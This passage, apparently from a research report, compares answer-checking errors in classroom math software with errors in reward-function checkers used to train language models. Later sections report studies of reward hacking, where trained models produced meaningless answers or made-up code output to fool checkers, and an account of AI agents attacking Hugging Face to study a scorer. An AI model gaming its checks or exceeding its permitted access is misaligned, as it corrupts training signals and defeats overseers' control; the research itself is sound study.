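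Penalties also determine how much a false negative harms a student. If the test rejects a student's correct answer, the student may try another form of the same expression and get 0.9. A less confident student may abandon the right answer and look for a mistake that isn't there. Question authors can reduce the harm by setting the penalty to zero on particular branches, such as the one for answers with the right value but the wrong form. A teacher can also switch penalties off for a whole quiz. In the thermodynamics course that Harjula and colleagues studied, students had unlimited attempts with no deductions.

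### Where disputed marks come from

When a student says the software rejected a correct answer, the cause may be in the comparison, the stored answer, the wording of the question or the student's own work. Each cause needs a different response from the teacher.

| Source | Example | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | WeBWorK can't evaluate the cube root of a negative number, so it sometimes rejects an equivalent answer | change the test points or the test |
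| Stored answer | the author stores ln\|x\| + c, so Int rejects ln x + c | store the other version, or state the convention |
| Wording | "simplify (x+1)(x+2)" doesn't say whether to multiply out | rewrite the instruction |
| Student | the student replaces √(t²) with t, although t can be negative | explain the mark |

A question's wording can also justify a mark that looks unfair. *Reasoning by equivalence* (Sangwin, 2019) shows a student's solution of a quadratic equation in which every line is correct. STACK gives it no marks because the question said to solve the equation by factoring and no line contains the factored form. The zero is defensible because the question named the method, although many teachers would have given something for the correct roots. It would have been a false negative if the question had only said "solve".

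Disputes reveal very little about false positives. Sangwin gives an example of one that would be hard to notice:

- x² − 6x + 9 = 0
- (x−5)(x−1) = −2 × 2
- x − 5 = −2 or x − 1 = 2
- x = 3

Each line has the same solution, 3, so a check that compares only the solutions of neighbouring lines accepts the argument. But the third line doesn't follow from the second, because two numbers can multiply to −4 without being −2 and 2. Sangwin remarks that good examples of such nonsense are surprisingly hard to find.

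### The square root of t²

In *Not Correctly Checking the Function*, Aubrey told WeBWorK's forum that the system had marked a student's correct answer wrong. His question asked students to differentiate functions that contain square roots of powers of t, and he wanted them to see that simplifying first makes the work easier. The student had simplified first. Aubrey suspected that the comparison at random points had failed and asked how he could see the points.

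Davide Cervone opened the student's version of the problem, which had the function

g(t) = 9/√(t⁸) + 2√(t²) − 8t¹⁰.

He simplified and differentiated it himself, and WeBWorK accepted his answer. (The formulas in his post leave out the factor of 9, presumably by mistake, because WeBWorK would almost certainly have rejected a derivative without it.) He then asked whether the student could have simplified √(t²) to t. The correct simplification is |t|, since √((−3)²) is 3.

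If she did, her derivative would have been −36/t⁵ + 2 − 80t⁹. This is right for positive t, but for negative t the middle term should be −2, so her answer would be too large by 4. WeBWorK tests both negative and positive values, so it can detect the mistake.

But it wouldn't always do so. The derivative is very large when t is close to 0 or −2, so a difference of 4 there falls within the 0.1% tolerance. With the default interval from −2 to 2, the mistake is detectable only between about −1.54 and −0.39. All five random test points would miss that range about 18% of the time, and the wrong answer would then pass.

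Aubrey also replied to his own post that he should have restricted t to positive values or used only odd powers inside the square roots. Odd powers work because the function is then undefined for negative t, and WeBWorK discards those points.

The fault was easy to miss when he wrote the problem. Each of the two square roots contained a random power of t from 2 to 9. Replacing √(t²) with t matters only if both powers are even and at least one of them is 2 or 6, because √(t⁴) and √(t⁸) are t² and t⁴ for any real t. Only 12 of the 64 combinations, about 19%, meet that condition, so an author who tried a handful of versions might well not have seen one.

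WeBWorK's rejection of the answer was defensible if Cervone's guess is right, since the question didn't say that t was positive. But the thread never shows what the student typed, so another mistake could have caused the rejection. Aubrey's concession is also reasonable. The question was meant to teach simplification before differentiation, and a student who had only worked with letters that stood for positive numbers could learn that lesson and still lose the mark. A teacher who receives such a complaint needs the student's exact answer and the version of the question before deciding who is right.

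### Using answer notes to find errors

A teacher who waits for complaints will miss most errors, so STACK also records how it reached each mark. Every answer test and every branch of the tree adds a short tag, and these tags make up the answer note. In an example from STACK's documentation, a student's response has the note "prt1-1-T" for the question's first tree and "prt2-1-F" for its second, which means that node 1 returned true in the first tree and false in the second.

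In the factoring question, x(2x−6) would produce a note containing ATFacForm_notfactored and prt1-2-F. In another version of the question, where the correct answer is 3x(x−4), the response x(3x−12) would produce the same note. STACK doesn't allow a question's random numbers in notes, because they would prevent it from grouping responses that took the same path.

STACK then reports how often each note occurred. If 40 out of 200 responses ended at prt1-1-F, the teacher can read those 40 answers together. Ten copies of the same correct expression would point to a false negative, which the teacher could fix by adding a node that accepts it, while a repeated wrong expression would point to a common misunderstanding that deserves its own feedback. To find false positives, the teacher also has to read some of the answers that STACK accepted.

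The notes also separate wrong answers from ones that STACK never marked. An exclamation mark means the tree didn't run. A note such as "prt1-bail" means the author's code stopped the tree before it marked anything, for instance because the student left an optional box empty.

Authors can check a question before students see it by writing sample answers with the score, penalty and note they expect. STACK submits each sample and reports a pass if all three match. According to an older version of the documentation, STACK compares only the last note from each tree, because specifying the complete route would discourage teachers from writing tests. A sample can therefore pass without taking the intended route. If a sample fails, the author's expectation may be wrong.

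### How STACK records its known failures

STACK's developers keep a similar set of samples for the answer tests themselves. These are unit tests, small checks that programmers run to see whether their code still behaves as it should. STACK publishes the results on pages that it generates from the tests, so question authors can look up what a test actually does. Each case has an "expected mark":

| Expected mark | Meaning | Example from FacForm, with 2x − 2 as the teacher's answer where one is needed |
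|---|---|---|
| 1 | the test accepts the answer | 2(x−1) |
| 0 | the test rejects the answer | 2x − 2 |
| negative | the test currently fails | 1/0 |

A negative mark can mean either that the test broke down and returned no verdict or that it ran normally but got the mathematics wrong. FacForm's list has about 70 cases, and only three have a negative mark. The test broke down on all three because they contain a division by zero. AlgEquiv's list also includes cases of the second kind, such as the test's rejection of |x²−4| for |x−2|·|x+2|. An author has to read the answer note to find out which kind of failure occurred. STACK prints TEST_FAILED in the row for Expanded's division by zero, so that failure is easy to recognize.

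A mark of 1 or 0 is what the developers expect the software to give, and a teacher may still disagree with it. For example, FacForm accepts 24(x − 1/4) as a factored form of 24x − 6, and the developers' expected mark is 1.

Although including the failures makes the software look worse, it lets an author who plans a question with absolute values find out in advance that AlgEquiv handles them badly. The list presumably helps the developers too, because a code change that repairs an old failure would produce a different result from the recorded one.

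### Evidence from comparisons with other marking

Bodnarchuk, Moskvychova and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric and Practical Comparison...*, counted how many marks teachers had to correct by hand. At a technical university in Kyiv in autumn 2024, 82 students took a test in Moodle's ordinary format and 89 took a STACK version. Both groups had to integrate a function such as (2x+3)·sin 4x by parts and enter seven steps of the solution in separate boxes.

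The ordinary test compared each entry with a list of patterns teachers had written. The list grew from 15 patterns for the seven boxes to 44 by the time of the study, because teachers kept adding correct or partly correct forms that students had typed. The STACK version used nine rules.

| | Ordinary Moodle test | STACK test |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 82 | 89 |
| Boxes marked | 574 | 623 |
| Marks corrected by hand | 25 | 2 |
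| Entries the software couldn't evaluate | 4 | 1 |

Teachers therefore corrected about 4.4% of the marks in the ordinary test and 0.3% in the STACK test. This is good evidence that algebraic comparison recognizes more correct answers than a list of patterns does, even one that teachers have improved over several years. The researchers didn't assign students to groups at random, but differences between the students probably can't explain most of such a large gap.

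The 0.3% figure comes from one exercise on one topic, so it is not a general error rate for STACK. The answers were products of simple polynomials, sines and cosines, which Maxima handles well. The teachers also reviewed only entries that the software had classed as ambiguous or hadn't recognized, so they would not have seen wrong answers that it had accepted.

Bodnarchuk and colleagues also found that the seven marks were more consistent with each other in the STACK test. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of this consistency, was 0.69, compared with 0.49 in the ordinary test. They link the difference to STACK's scoring. But they calculated both figures after teachers had corrected the marks, so most recognition errors should already have been fixed. Differences between the two groups of students, or in the rules for partial credit, could explain the result just as well.

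### How much of an examination can software mark?

In a study published in 2016, Sangwin and Nadine Köcher went through specimen papers for the International Baccalaureate's higher-level mathematics course, which students take at about 18. They compared each question with the official mark scheme and asked which marks STACK could award in the same way. Sangwin (2019), in *Online proof and elementary mathematics from an educational perspective*, gives the results:

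- STACK could award 18% of the marks exactly as the scheme required.
- It could award 37% if a correct final answer also earned the marks for the method it implied.
- Another way of counting found that 36% of the marks were for line-by-line algebra, in which each line has to be equivalent to the one before.
- Taking the larger of the last two figures for each question gave 61%.

The gap between 18% and 37% exists because examiners want to see the method. A student who writes only the correct answer may not get full marks, and an answer test that receives only the final expression cannot check the working.

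Sangwin later repeated the analysis with newer versions of STACK that could check line-by-line algebra. STACK could award exactly 47 of 130 marks (36%) for the 2015 Scottish Higher papers, and 61 of 100 for the 2018 Advanced Higher. Some of the increase must come from the improved software, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the papers were different.

These studies also don't measure accuracy. Sangwin, who designed STACK, judged which marks the software could award but didn't use any students' scripts. Even if a question is suitable for automatic marking, its tree may reject some correct answers.

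### Using STACK in a real examination

Sangwin's account of a first-year linear algebra course comes closest to a test with real scripts. He and his colleagues took two past papers and found that STACK could award 109 of the 240 marks, or 45%, in a way faithful to the originals. Most of the remaining marks were for justification. From 2017 they used the automated questions in a practice examination before the written one. The results were broadly comparable with those on paper, and no students complained of inaccurate or unfair marking.

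During the pandemic, STACK questions became part of the real assessment. The time needed for marking fell sharply:

| Year | Marking | Students | Days of marking | Minutes per script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | by hand | 650 | 35 | 22 |
| 2020–21 | STACK and by hand | 718 | 22 | 13 |
| 2021–22 | STACK only | 814 | 2 | 1 |

The two days in the last row were spent checking the results and giving partial credit for unanticipated answers. Such a review is easier in an examination than in a practice exercise because teachers can correct the trees before students see their marks.

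In 2020–21, markers liked sharing the work with STACK. For a question on eigenvalues, STACK checked the numbers and a marker judged whether the student knew the method, so the marker didn't have to follow an arithmetic slip through the rest of the working. Sangwin thought the fully automatic version was respectable but planned to bring back some human marking, because STACK couldn't assess free-form justification. A recent version of STACK adds a box for typed proofs and lets authors mark most other kinds of input by hand.

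Broadly similar results are weak evidence that individual marks were right. Two examinations can have the same average mark even if the marking in one rejects some correct answers and accepts some incorrect ones. The lack of complaints is also hard to interpret, because students often don't recognize a correct answer written in another form, as the Estonian study of trigonometric equations found.

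None of these studies had teachers and software independently mark the same answers and then counted the disagreements. There appears to be no published false-negative rate for STACK, WeBWorK, Numbas or Möbius as a whole. Such a rate would be hard to define because it would depend on the mix of questions and how carefully they were written.

A university could still measure the rate for its own course by having teachers mark a random sample of rejected answers and another of accepted ones, without knowing how the software had marked them. The samples would need to be fairly large. Even if teachers checked 300 rejected answers and found them all wrong, up to about 1% of the rejections could still be mistakes.

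## How equivalence errors in reward functions affect training

Researchers have measured how often the checkers in reward functions reject correct answers. A checker decides whether a language model's final answer matches the reference answer. Its errors are easier to count than a classroom system's because one model can write thousands of answers and another can mark them. Researchers have also trained the same model with different checkers to see how the errors affect training.

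### How Math-Verify compares two answers

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, publishes a widely used checker called Math-Verify. It first tidies the formatting of an answer and turns it into a SymPy expression, according to the copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. It then compares the result with the reference answer in several ways, which the documentation, *Math Verify*, lists:

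- It compares the two answers as strings, then checks whether SymPy treats them as the same expression, as with a + b and b + a.
- It checks whether their numerical values agree to a set precision. For example, it accepts 0.333333 for 1/3.
- It subtracts one from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero.
- It has separate rules for inequalities, so that a ≤ b matches b ≥ a, and for sets and intervals.

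Math-Verify's subtraction check works like AlgEquiv, but its numerical check is looser, since AlgEquiv would reject 0.333333 for 1/3. Math-Verify also ignores most differences of form, so it should accept (x+1)² as an answer to "expand (x+1)²".

The order of the two answers matters in Math-Verify, as it does in STACK. The code for the open-source project CAMEL-AI's interface to Math-Verify (*Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*) includes a warning to put the reference answer first. The code also reports an error if either answer can't be parsed, much like STACK's "fail".

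A reinforcement learning library from PyTorch uses Math-Verify if it is installed and otherwise compares strings. The same training script could therefore accept 0.5 for 1/2 on one computer and reject it on another.

### Errors outside the comparison

A correct answer can also get no reward because the software extracted the wrong text or the reference answer is wrong, and a better equivalence test fixes neither problem.

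Extraction means finding the final answer in a long text. NVIDIA advises programmers to take the last marked answer, so that the software doesn't grade an intermediate result. It also advises them to count opening and closing braces, because a search that stops at the first closing brace would cut off part of a fraction. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

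Wrong reference answers do more lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers and trained on the result. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. But 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the original reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed, so the experiment did not test only wrong references.

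The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that parsing a stored reference answer can change the mathematical expression, so even a correct reference can become wrong.

### Measured error rates

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that each checker accepted. The first four datasets contain mathematics problems, and the last covers general science.

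| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (mostly string matching) | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

False positives were rare, with at least 98% of the answers each checker accepted being correct. According to the paper's introduction, rule-based checkers recognise 86% of correct answers on average, but that figure matches the VERL row. Math-Verify's average on the four mathematics datasets is about 93%.

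OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answers were correct. Two people checked 1,000 of its judgments and agreed with it closely. GPT-4o compared each extracted answer with the reference and didn't solve the problem itself, so these figures mostly leave out extraction errors and wrong references.

The rejected answers included n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24, where the reference was the binomial coefficient "n choose 4", and 45°, where the reference was π/4. The two angles are equal, but a checker that receives only the answers has no indication that the question was about an angle.

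Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers missed more correct answers from stronger models, probably because stronger models solve harder problems, which have more complicated answers. The models they tested are now old, so Math-Verify may miss more correct answers from current models unless its developers have improved it.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure for another rule-based checker, Prime Verifier. Of 226,000 answers the checker had rejected, 87,000, or 38.5%, were correct. That percentage is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract presents it as a share of all the model's responses. The model had written four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems, about a million in total. If Prime Verifier accepted most of the rest and those were correct, it rejected roughly 10% of the correct answers.

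Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed that it was. They checked 200 of these answers by hand and found one mistake. However, their standard was lenient. Their examples of false negatives include 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which many teachers would reject if the question asked for an exact value or two decimal places.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrites known correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, which removes the need for a judge. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% with its default settings, and the lowest figure came from a setting that reads only plain expressions.

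About half of the rewrites changed only spaces or punctuation, so these aren't error rates for real answers. Such changes, which could be as small as adding a full stop to an expression, caused 93% of Math-Verify's failures under the default settings. Without these rewrites, its acceptance rate would be about 97%, which suggests that it has trouble parsing answers rather than comparing them. However, it rejected 37.5% of the rewritten sets.

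Xin also found that a checker with a relative tolerance of 0.01% wrongly accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. The checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it could read when the reference was 10,000 or more.

### Eight answers to one problem

Suppose the reference answer is the interval (−∞, −5), and a model writes eight answers. Two give the interval, two give the equivalent inequality k < −5, and four are wrong. The checker doesn't match the inequality to the reference answer, so it gives a reward of 1 to the two intervals and 0 to the other six answers. Xu and colleagues list this pair of notations among their examples of false negatives.

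Many training methods score each answer relative to the others in its group. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues used, calculates

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With two rewards of 1 and six of 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. An accepted answer scores 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and a rejected one scores about −0.58. With accurate marking, the mean and the standard deviation would both be 0.5.

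| Answer | Number | Score with accurate marking | Score with this checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−∞, −5) | 2 | +1 | +1.73 |
| k < −5 | 2 | +1 | −0.58 |
| wrong | 4 | −1 | −0.58 |

The score applies to the whole answer, including the reasoning. If the four correct answers used the same reasoning, the scores for that reasoning add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58, or about +2.3, compared with +4 under accurate marking. The model therefore still learns to solve the problem, but more slowly.

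It also learns which notation to use. The interval gets a larger boost than it would with accurate marking, while training discourages the inequality as much as a wrong answer. The boost is larger still when the accepted form is rare. If only one of the eight answers had been accepted, that answer would have scored +2.65.

Some versions of the method don't divide by the standard deviation. The accepted answers then score +0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25, so the model still learns to prefer the interval.

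If the checker rejects all four correct answers, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. This was common early in the training runs that Xu and colleagues studied. Prime Verifier rejected every answer for about half of the problems, but language models that re-marked the answers did so for only 35%. False negatives therefore wasted about 15% of the problems.

If the reference answers use one notation consistently, the model can learn it with little harm and stop losing rewards. This is harder when some references are intervals and others are inequalities, because the model can't predict which form the checker will accept. In the training runs of Xu and colleagues, about 20% of answers on average were false negatives, and the rate stayed high throughout, so the models evidently didn't learn to avoid most of these errors. But the researchers had chosen difficult problems,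 and the rate would probably be lower in ordinary training.

### Training with a better checker

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with Math-Verify alone and with a combined checker, which ran Math-Verify first and then used a small language model to recheck any answer that Math-Verify rejected. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two rows show averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last row shows results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

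| Training problems | Before training | Math-Verify | Combined checker | Combined checker that the model exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The combined checker improved accuracy by about two points on mathematics and 3.6 points on science, where Math-Verify misses more than half of the correct answers. Some of the two-point gain could be due to chance, but accuracy improved on all three datasets. The combined checker increased training time on DeepScaleR by about a quarter.

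Xu and colleagues trained a second checker, TinyV, to recheck the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. TinyV added only 6% to the training time. Average accuracy rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for a version specialised in mathematics.

Most of this gain came from a benchmark of 250 problems that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to mark. Qwen2.5-7B's score on it rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Its average on the other three benchmarks rose by only 0.2 points, and the specialised model's by 1.6. These averages could understate the benefit, because the researchers marked the three benchmarks with Prime Verifier, and a model trained with that checker may have learned the answer forms it accepts.

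Developers could avoid the difficulty by training only on problems with simple numerical answers, but the model may then do worse on problems whose answers are hard to mark. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, and it scored 53.0% on the hard-to-mark benchmark, compared with 58.6% after training on harder-to-mark problems with the same imperfect checker. The two sets of problems differed in other ways too, so marking may not explain the whole gap. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong model-based checker matters most when the training answers are hard to verify.

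A more accurate checker doesn't always produce a much better model. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker, xVerify, that was far more accurate than Math-Verify at marking a fixed set of answers but improved training by only 0.8 points.

Another approach is to keep the checker and adjust the training calculation for its errors. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat the false-positive and false-negative rates separately. They estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending some rejected answers to a small language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real rule-based checker. It failed when the reference answers were wrong.

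### When the model exploits the checker

A language model can recognise correct answers that no rule covers, but it can also accept nonsense. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on 500 MATH problems in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

Huang and colleagues trained a small language model specifically to mark answers, and it performed better than the original version on a fixed test. The last column of the training table covers the run that used it as the second checker on DeepScaleR. After about 450 training steps, the rewards suddenly rose while the true quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to give certain meaningless answers that the checker accepted. The table doesn't show this decline because it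 reports the best result from each mathematics run.

Running Math-Verify first couldn't prevent this, because the combined checker sends every answer Math-Verify rejects to the language model. Math-Verify correctly rejected the meaningless answers, but the language model then accepted them.

Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of misleading answer on a range of checkers. One kind fooled one of the checkers 77.9% of the time. Larger checkers were usually harder to fool. xVerify was among the most resistant, and the model being trained didn't exploit it. The researchers think this is because xVerify gives its verdict directly, whereas the more vulnerable checkers first write out their reasoning, which a misleading answer can influence.

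A vulnerable checker can also seem safe for a while. The small language model used as the checker in the successful DeepScaleR run accepted more than 20% of several kinds of misleading answer when tested separately. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model they were training wasn't strong enough to find the weakness, so the same checker might fail when used to train a stronger model.

Training a checker on known tricks reduces false positives but doesn't eliminate them. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Li and colleagues used this training to prevent all eight collapses that false positives had caused in earlier runs. A new search still found tricks that fooled the checker between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

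### Random errors and systematic errors

A random error is equally likely for every correct answer, or for every wrong one. A systematic error depends on the problem or on something in the answer, such as its format. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds by adding them to an otherwise accurate checker. They trained two open models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which software can always calculate the right answer.

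| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| random false positives or false negatives | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| rejects correct answers that use a common formatting symbol | slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| accepts wrong answers that are close to the correct one | accuracy stops improving too early |
| accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | accuracy stops improving too early |
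| accepts any answer that contains "python" | accuracy falls almost to zero |

A model can get around a systematic false negative by changing its format while still solving the problem, but a systematic false positive lets it earn the reward without solving the problem. When the checker accepted answers that were only close, almost every answer earned a reward by about step 50. If all the rewards in a group are 1, every score is 0, so training put little pressure on the model to become more accurate.

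The two keywords had different effects because each came with different behavior. The model put "Certainly" at the start of its answers, and its arithmetic mostly stayed correct. With "python", it began to write code that it couldn't run and made up the output. The checker's initial error rate therefore didn't predict the result. Even a rare false positive could ruin training if the model learned to produce it.

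Most equivalence errors in rule-based checkers are systematic false negatives. These did relatively little damage in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, but they may do more with real checkers. Their checker rejected one format, which the model could avoid in every answer, whereas a real checker may reject a fraction in one problem and an interval in the next. This could explain why Huang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found lower final accuracy with checkers that rejected more correct answers.

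A loose numerical tolerance is more worrying because it accepts answers that are close but wrong. The checker that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 has this fault. Xin didn't train a model with it, and the fault affects only large answers, so its effect in practice is unknown.

### How much error training can tolerate

A simple calculation shows why training can survive many random errors. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − FN, where FN is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns one with probability FP, the false-positive rate. The average advantage of being correct is

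J = 1 − FN − FP.

If a checker randomly rejects 7% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, J (the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) is 0.93. If it randomly reverses 40% of all marks, J is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so correct answers still earn more on average than wrong ones. If it reverses 50%, J is 0 and the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct.

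Experiments partly support this. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of problems while training Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on 500 MATH problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under accurate marking. When the rewards were reversed on half of the problems, the model didn't learn.

But J doesn't fully predict how errors affect training. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Rad and colleagues (2026) found that false positives did more harm than false negatives on programming tasks, even when J was the same. In another programming experiment, Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers lowered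 them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

The choice of model also weakens the evidence that training tolerates reward errors. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on the MATH problems when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards.

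Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen many of the problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for more than half of the problems. An experiment that uses such a model and benchmark could make a bad checker look harmless, so researchers need to repeat it with other models and with problems published after those models were trained.

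## Which assessment practices carry over to reward functions

The argument for borrowing from classroom systems has two premises:

1. An answer test and a reward function both decide whether a response meets a question's criterion.
2. Both often use the same kind of algebra software.

If both are true, people who design reward functions should expect the failures that teachers have already found.

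The first premise holds when the reward depends only on the final answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that if the designer also wants to encourage valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. The criterion is also harder to find in a training set. Whoever writes a STACK question states the criterion by choosing a test, but a training problem usually comes with only a reference answer, so one programmer's idea of "match" applies to every problem.

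Reward functions and assessment systems mostly compare answers in similar ways. Lambda Feedback marks students' work with SymPy, and Math-Verify uses SymPy for rewards. *VERIFY-RL* (2026), which trains models on calculus, gives a reward of 1 if SymPy simplifies the difference between the two answers to zero. The AlgEquiv answer test does the same check with Maxima.

The premise is less true of the software that reads the answer. *rStar2-Agent* (2025) reports that Math-Verify and Prime Verifier struggle to match (a+b)(b+c)(c+a) with (a+c)(c+b)(b+a). These differ only in order, and any computer algebra system can show that they are equal, so the fault probably lies in how the checkers read them. One of the checkers that Xin tested compares strings, then compares numerical values, then uses SymPy. Its only failures were the 12.7% of inputs it couldn't read.

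The same kinds of comparison error occur in computer-aided assessment and in reward functions. For example, Cai and colleagues describe a checker that rejected 0.028672 for 448/15625, although the two are equal. But designers can't use classroom records to predict how often a reward function will fail, and those records contain little about reading answers from free text.

### Four differences between students and models

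**Training optimises the model against the checker.** A student who finds a wrong answer that passes gains a few marks, but training makes a model that finds one more likely to write it again. In a striking case of AI systems studying how they were scored, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to understand how the scorer worked in an evaluation of hacking tasks, rather than to steal the answers.

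**Few training problems have an author who can choose an answer test.** *MiroMind-M1* (2025) drew on four collections of problems, the largest with 896,000, which is too many for anyone to choose a test for each by hand.

**Responses arrive as free text.** STACK can show students how it interprets a typed answer before grading it. A model gets no such preview, and it may add words or units to its answer. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer was the main cause of the false negatives they studied.

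Many of the repairs to WeBWorK began when a teacher reported that a student's answer had been rejected. Training produces no such reports. When a reward function wrongly rejects an answer, the model becomes less likely to give that answer again. False positives are no easier to notice, because they raise the reward.

### Which practices have training evidence

The table covers eight assessment practices. "In use" means researchers have trained a model with something similar but haven't measured its effect separately.

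| Practice | Training evidence |
|---|---|
| Store the intended sense of equality with each problem | in use, in one specialised task |
| Combine symbolic and numerical tests | in use; experiments show that loose tolerances do harm |
| Choose test points within the domain | in use |
| Test a defining property | in use, with good results |
| Refuse answers that restate the question | in use; a similar check worked in a logic task |
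| Treat a failed test as missing data | in use for unreadable reference answers |
| Publish test cases with known failures | none for publishing; one experiment supports testing checkers before training |
| Audit refused answers in groups | good for auditing, none for grouping |

### Storing the intended sense of equality

Each training problem could have a label specifying which tests the reward function should run, such as "same value", "expanded" or "correct to two decimal places". For "expand (x+1)²", the label would list a value test and a form test, so a model that copied out (x+1)² would get no reward. For a problem whose answer is 600/7, the label would specify whether 85.71 is acceptable.

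Labelling would take the most work. At 30 seconds a problem, a person would need 350 hours to label the 42,000 problems in rStar2-Agent's training set. A language model could do it faster but would make mistakes, and a label that is too strict could make the reward function reject most correct answers to a problem.

It is easier for developers to leave out problems that need a label. The rStar2-Agent developers kept only problems with integer answers because they considered algebraic equivalence too hard to check. *Magistral* (2025) and *Big-Math* (2025) exclude proofs and questions with several parts, and MiroMind-M1's developers dropped problems with answers longer than 20 characters. This is sensible for a model that will mainly solve competition problems with numerical answers, but it is a poor way to teach algebra, where the answer is often an expression. Xu and colleagues got worse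 results on hard-to-mark problems after training only on easily marked ones.

*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) provides the closest training evidence. The model has to find a counterexample to a theorem with one condition removed, and each theorem has its own symbolic checker. After training, the model's score on real analysis rose by 0.23, although only 6.7% of the training problems were on that subject. This shows that a separate criterion for each problem can work in training, but not that it works better than a shared one.

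The same experiment is a reason not to copy partial credit along with the criterion. Giving part marks for meeting some of the theorem's conditions left the model worse calibrated, so its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. In VERIFY-RL, bonuses for steps such as naming the right calculus rule added only one point to accuracy. A model receives only the number, without the feedback that makes part marks useful to a student who reads it.

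### Combining symbolic and numerical tests

A reward function, like a classroom system, could use the symbolic test to accept answers and the numerical test to reject them, and record the rest as undecided.

The numerical test shouldn't be able to accept a symbolic answer by itself. Xin's three-step checker allows this, which is why it accepts 10,001 for 10,000. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted any answer within 10% of the correct one reduced one model's final accuracy from 85.6% to 69.2% and another's from 93.5% to 54.3%. They also trained an instruction-tuned model that could get close to most answers from the start. Its accuracy stopped improving too early with a tolerance of 0.01%, the same as in Xin's checker, and fell with every larger tolerance they tried.

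Those problems were sums of decimals, where a near miss is easy to produce. Near misses also occur in calculus, as *Func-JEPA* (2026) shows with a system that isn't trained by reinforcement learning. SymPy confirmed the system's antiderivatives for 91.7% of 300 test functions, but 99.3% gave a definite integral within 1% of the correct value. A checker with a 1% tolerance on that integral would have accepted about 23 answers that SymPy couldn't confirm. The paper describes such answers as close approximations.

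A tolerance is appropriate when closeness is the goal. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a model to find formulas that fit data, and rewards both symbolic equivalence and numerical fit. For that task, a formula that fits well may be useful even if it isn't the expected one, whereas an approximate antiderivative is a wrong answer to a calculus question.

Running two tests takes longer, and slow comparisons can delay training. The rStar2-Agent developers moved Math-Verify to a separate service because some answers took so long to check that processors sat idle. The more serious drawback is that an undecided answer still needs a reward, and any rule for assigning that reward can introduce new errors.

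### Choosing test points within the domain

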